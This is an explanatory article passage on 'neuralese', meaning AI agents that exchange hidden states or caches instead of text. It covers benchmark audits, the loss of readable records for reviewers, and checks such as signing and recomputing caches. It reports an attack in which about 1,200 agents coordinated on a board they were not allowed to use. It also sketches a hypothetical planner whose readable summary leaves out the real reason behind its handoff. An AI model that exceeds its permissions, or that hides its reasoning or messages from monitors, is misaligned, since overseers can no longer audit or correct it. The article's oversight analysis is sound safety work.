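LatentMAS agents also reason without words. An agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token, and repeats this for several steps before passing on its cache. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that LatentMAS finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text, generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens and was up to 14.6% more accurate.

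The typical gain in accuracy over text was much smaller. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) cites LatentMAS's own figure of 2.8% across nine benchmarks for agents working in sequence. The gain was 5.1 points on one programming benchmark, but LatentMAS did slightly worse than text on several others.

Interlat's hidden states are more compact than the key-value cache. In Qwen3-8B, one layer's hidden state has 4,096 numbers per token, an eighteenth as many as the cache. But it doesn't include the keys that would let the receiver attend to the sender's earlier tokens.

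C2C is the design for teams of different models. It uses a small network, called a projector, to convert one model's cache into a form that another can use. If every pair of models needed a projector in each direction, a team of five would need 20 projectors.

Liu describes a growing preference for mixed designs, which use text where people need to read the result, such as final answers and justifications, and internal states for intermediate exchanges. Liu also warns against ranking the methods by their published gains, because the papers use different models, hardware, context lengths and definitions of delay.

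### Whether the receiver uses the content

A team that scores higher with caches may not owe the gain to what is in them. Receiving any cache at all could change how a model behaves. In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an audit that separates the two effects by giving the receiver a cache from a different example. They ran questions in batches of 20 and shifted the caches within each batch, so that every question got the cache meant for another. The receivers got exactly the same set of caches as before, and only the pairing changed:

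value of the content = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with another example's cache

They also tried a cache of all zeros and a cache of random numbers with the same average and spread as the real one.

One test made the receiver depend on the sender for information. The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a multiple-choice question about which of the four names went with a given signal word, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy as the receiver, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

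| System | Facts given as text | Right cache | Another example's cache | Cache with irrelevant facts | Blank cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 100 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 99.8 | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| C2C | 99.8 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly. When it was given another example's cache, its accuracy fell below chance, because about 64% of its answers were correct for that other example. Results were similar with four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B answered only 84% to 86% of questions correctly from the right cache, compared with almost all of them from text.

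KVComm passed on some content, since accuracy was 9 points higher with the right cache than with another example's. Its gain over a cache with irrelevant facts was about a tenth of LatentMAS's gain. KVComm sent 11 of the 36 layers, and Cheng and colleagues chose those layers using the same kind of question, so the result might be worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts with C2C. Someone who compared the right cache only with a blank one would have found a 17-point gain and probably attributed it to the cache's content. The team tested a single released projector, and they don't conclude that C2C's published gains are false. A projector trained on questions that both models can read may never have had to carry private facts.

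The other test used ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver has the full question and can often answer it alone. The table gives LatentMAS's accuracy in per cent over five runs of 500 questions each.

| Model and benchmark | Right cache | Another example's cache | Difference | Blank cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 90.8 | 89.2 | +1.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 88.3 | 88.1 | +0.2 | 95.8 |
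| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 96.6 | 97.0 | −0.4 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 75.2 | 74.8 | +0.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 | −0.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, science | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 |

Only the first row shows a statistically clear benefit from the content. In all seven rows, the tests could rule out an effect as large as the 2.8-point gain claimed for LatentMAS. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, Cheng and colleagues found no benefit but couldn't rule out one that large.

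On medical questions, a blank cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while a cache about a different question lowered it by only 0.4. Testing with a blank cache can therefore exaggerate how much the cache's specific content matters, as can replacing an agent's message with an empty one. On science questions, the smallest model scored 7.5 points higher with a blank cache than with the right one, so the relay was harmful there. Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to less than 2% in every run, which confirms that the cache affects the receiver.

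This is strong evidence that LatentMAS's benchmark scores, at least on these tasks, don't come from one agent passing another useful information about the question. The audit didn't compare caches with text messages, so it doesn't challenge the savings in time and tokens. It also left out the programming benchmarks, including the one with the 5.1-point gain, because they have too few problems for the design. Cheng and colleagues mention a separate audit of LatentMAS by Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu, who also concluded that overall accuracy doesn't show what a latent message contributes.

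A working team may resemble the private-facts test more than the benchmarks. The shop's solver hasn't seen the planner's search, so the planner's cache could contain information that is new to it. But text containing the right facts did at least as well as a cache in every system tested. The case for latent communication is strongest when the sender has a lot of relevant information and can't tell which part the receiver will need.

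### What a reviewer loses and can recover

If the planner passed the solver a cache instead of a brief, the shop's owner would have no message to read after the refunds broke. Methods that find faults from a written log would also have no record of the handoff that mattered.

How much of the message a reviewer can check depends on how the sender produced the cache. If the sender only read text, the reviewer can read the same text and know everything the cache could contain, but can't see which part the receiver used. If the sender also reasoned by feeding hidden states back into itself, as in LatentMAS, no text exists for those steps.

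The reviewer can recover some of the content by giving the cache to another copy of the model and asking it questions, such as "Does anything else use this function?" LatentMAS's perfect score on private facts suggests that this works for simple facts. But the reviewer has to think of the right question, and a fact can be in the cache without having influenced the solver. To test whether the refund warning influenced it, the reviewer could recompute the cache from notes without the warning and replay the solver from there, which requires the cache to be saved but not readable.

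Researchers are also building tools that decode internal states into words. In 2017, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein translated the signals of simple trained agents. In a game where cars had to cross a junction safely, the signals meant roughly "Proceed" and "Done", according to Modern Robotics' *What is 'neuralese'?* (2026). A large model's states are much harder to decode. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described its decoding tools as "not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense" (quoted by Modern Robotics).

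More simply, the sender could write a readable summary alongside the cache. But the two are separate outputs, and rewarding the team's result doesn't require them to agree. The planner's summary might read "Fix the dates in the sales report and leave refunds alone", while its cache also covers a note that the refund tests are slow and usually pass. If the solver skips those tests because of the note, the summary is accurate but omits the reason.

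A developer can check whether the solver is using something that the summary doesn't contain by keeping the summary fixed, swapping the cache, and seeing whether the solver's behaviour changes. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of this test by giving the receiver the invented facts as text along with a cache from another example. The receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, so in that case it relied on the text.

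### Checking that a cache is the right one

A person might notice that a brief about invoices has reached an agent working on refunds, but nobody would notice a misdirected cache. In the private-facts test, the receiver mostly followed the wrong cache, which was well formed and would have passed checks on its size or average values.

Labels and signatures can prevent this kind of mix-up. The sender's software attaches a label naming the task and the sender, then signs the label and the cache together. The receiver's software rejects the cache if the signature doesn't match or the label belongs to another task. This detects accidental swaps and tampering in transit, but it doesn't show that the content is true or harmless. If the sender has read a planted instruction, its cache will include the effects of that instruction and still be correctly signed.

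A stronger check recomputes the cache from the sender's recorded input. In LatentMAS the sender makes no random choices before it passes on its cache, so the same model with the same input should produce nearly the same numbers. The comparison needs some tolerance for rounding differences between machines, and that tolerance could hide very small changes. Recomputing every cache would use up much of the time the system saved, so a developer might check only a random sample or the handoffs that precede irreversible actions.

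### Microsoft's warning about "neuralese"

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, brought the subject to a wide audience on December 8, 2026, when he warned in *AI safety can't wait* that agents are starting to communicate in "language that humans don't understand, called neuralese" (Smith, 2026). He added that leading laboratories are developing models that do more of their reasoning internally, where it is hard to monitor.

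Microsoft's longer report from the same month, *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and for externally verifiable records of agents' actions. According to Baronchelli's *Neuralese in plain English* (2026), the report also argues that developers should be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in AI research. Scribner reports that a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* bars the company's models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems.

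There is little evidence about deployed systems. Scribner points out that Smith didn't specify which agents communicate this way or how common it is. The best-known incident in Microsoft's report is the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have. Dominican Republic Post's *What is neuralese, the AI ‘language’ Microsoft is warning about?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, states that these agents did not use neuralese and that investigators reconstructed the attack by reading their messages and reasoning. The incident shows that agents can coordinate without permission and that readable messages help investigators afterwards.

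Sceptics pointed to the lack of evidence. *Microsoft* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, said in its headline that the internet had panicked and that proof was lacking. Modern Robotics treats the warning as a sign of where the technology is heading, because the known examples come from research laboratories.

Part of the dispute is about what "neuralese" means. Andreas and colleagues proposed the word in 2017 for lists of numbers that agents learned to send each other. Baronchelli says Microsoft uses it for any AI reasoning or communication that people can't see or understand. If the word includes shorthand in text, like the phrases from the simulated towns, Smith's sentence is already true of some agents. If it means passing internal states, nobody has publicly shown that deployed agents do it, and the sceptics are right.

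There is better evidence that single models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Modern Robotics reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong school student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Unwritten reasoning makes agents harder to monitor even if every message between them is in plain English, but it isn't communication between agents.

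The worry about the future doesn't depend on Smith's claim about the present. A fourfold gain in speed is a strong commercial reason to adopt latent communication, but doing so would deprive investigators of useful evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Al Jazeera that the Hugging Face investigation would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning.

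### Why models from different companies still exchange text

A company that sells access to a hosted model normally lets customers send text, images or files and returns text. Latent communication requires reading the model's hidden states and inserting a cache from elsewhere, which these customers can't do, so the methods in Liu's survey depend on open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

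Companies would have to solve several problems before connecting their models this way. Two models may differ in their number of layers and the size of their keys, and even models of the same shape learn to use the numbers differently. A projector can in principle translate between them, but it has to be trained with access to both models, and an update to either could make it useless. Compatibility isn't guaranteed even within one design. Cheng and colleagues couldn't get Llama-3.2-3B to use LatentMAS's relay at all.

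Sending caches between data centres would also be slow. At 147 kilobytes per token, the cache for a 10,000-token context takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with tens of kilobytes for the text. A company would have reason to keep its model's internal states private, since they could reveal confidential instructions or help a competitor copy the model. Text avoids all these problems, and both companies can keep a record their staff can read.

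These obstacles mostly disappear when a company runs many copies of its own model in one data centre. The copies share parameters, the company has full access to them, and the connections between machines are fast. If latent communication spreads, it will probably start there, and customers who see only the final text couldn't tell that the copies were using it.
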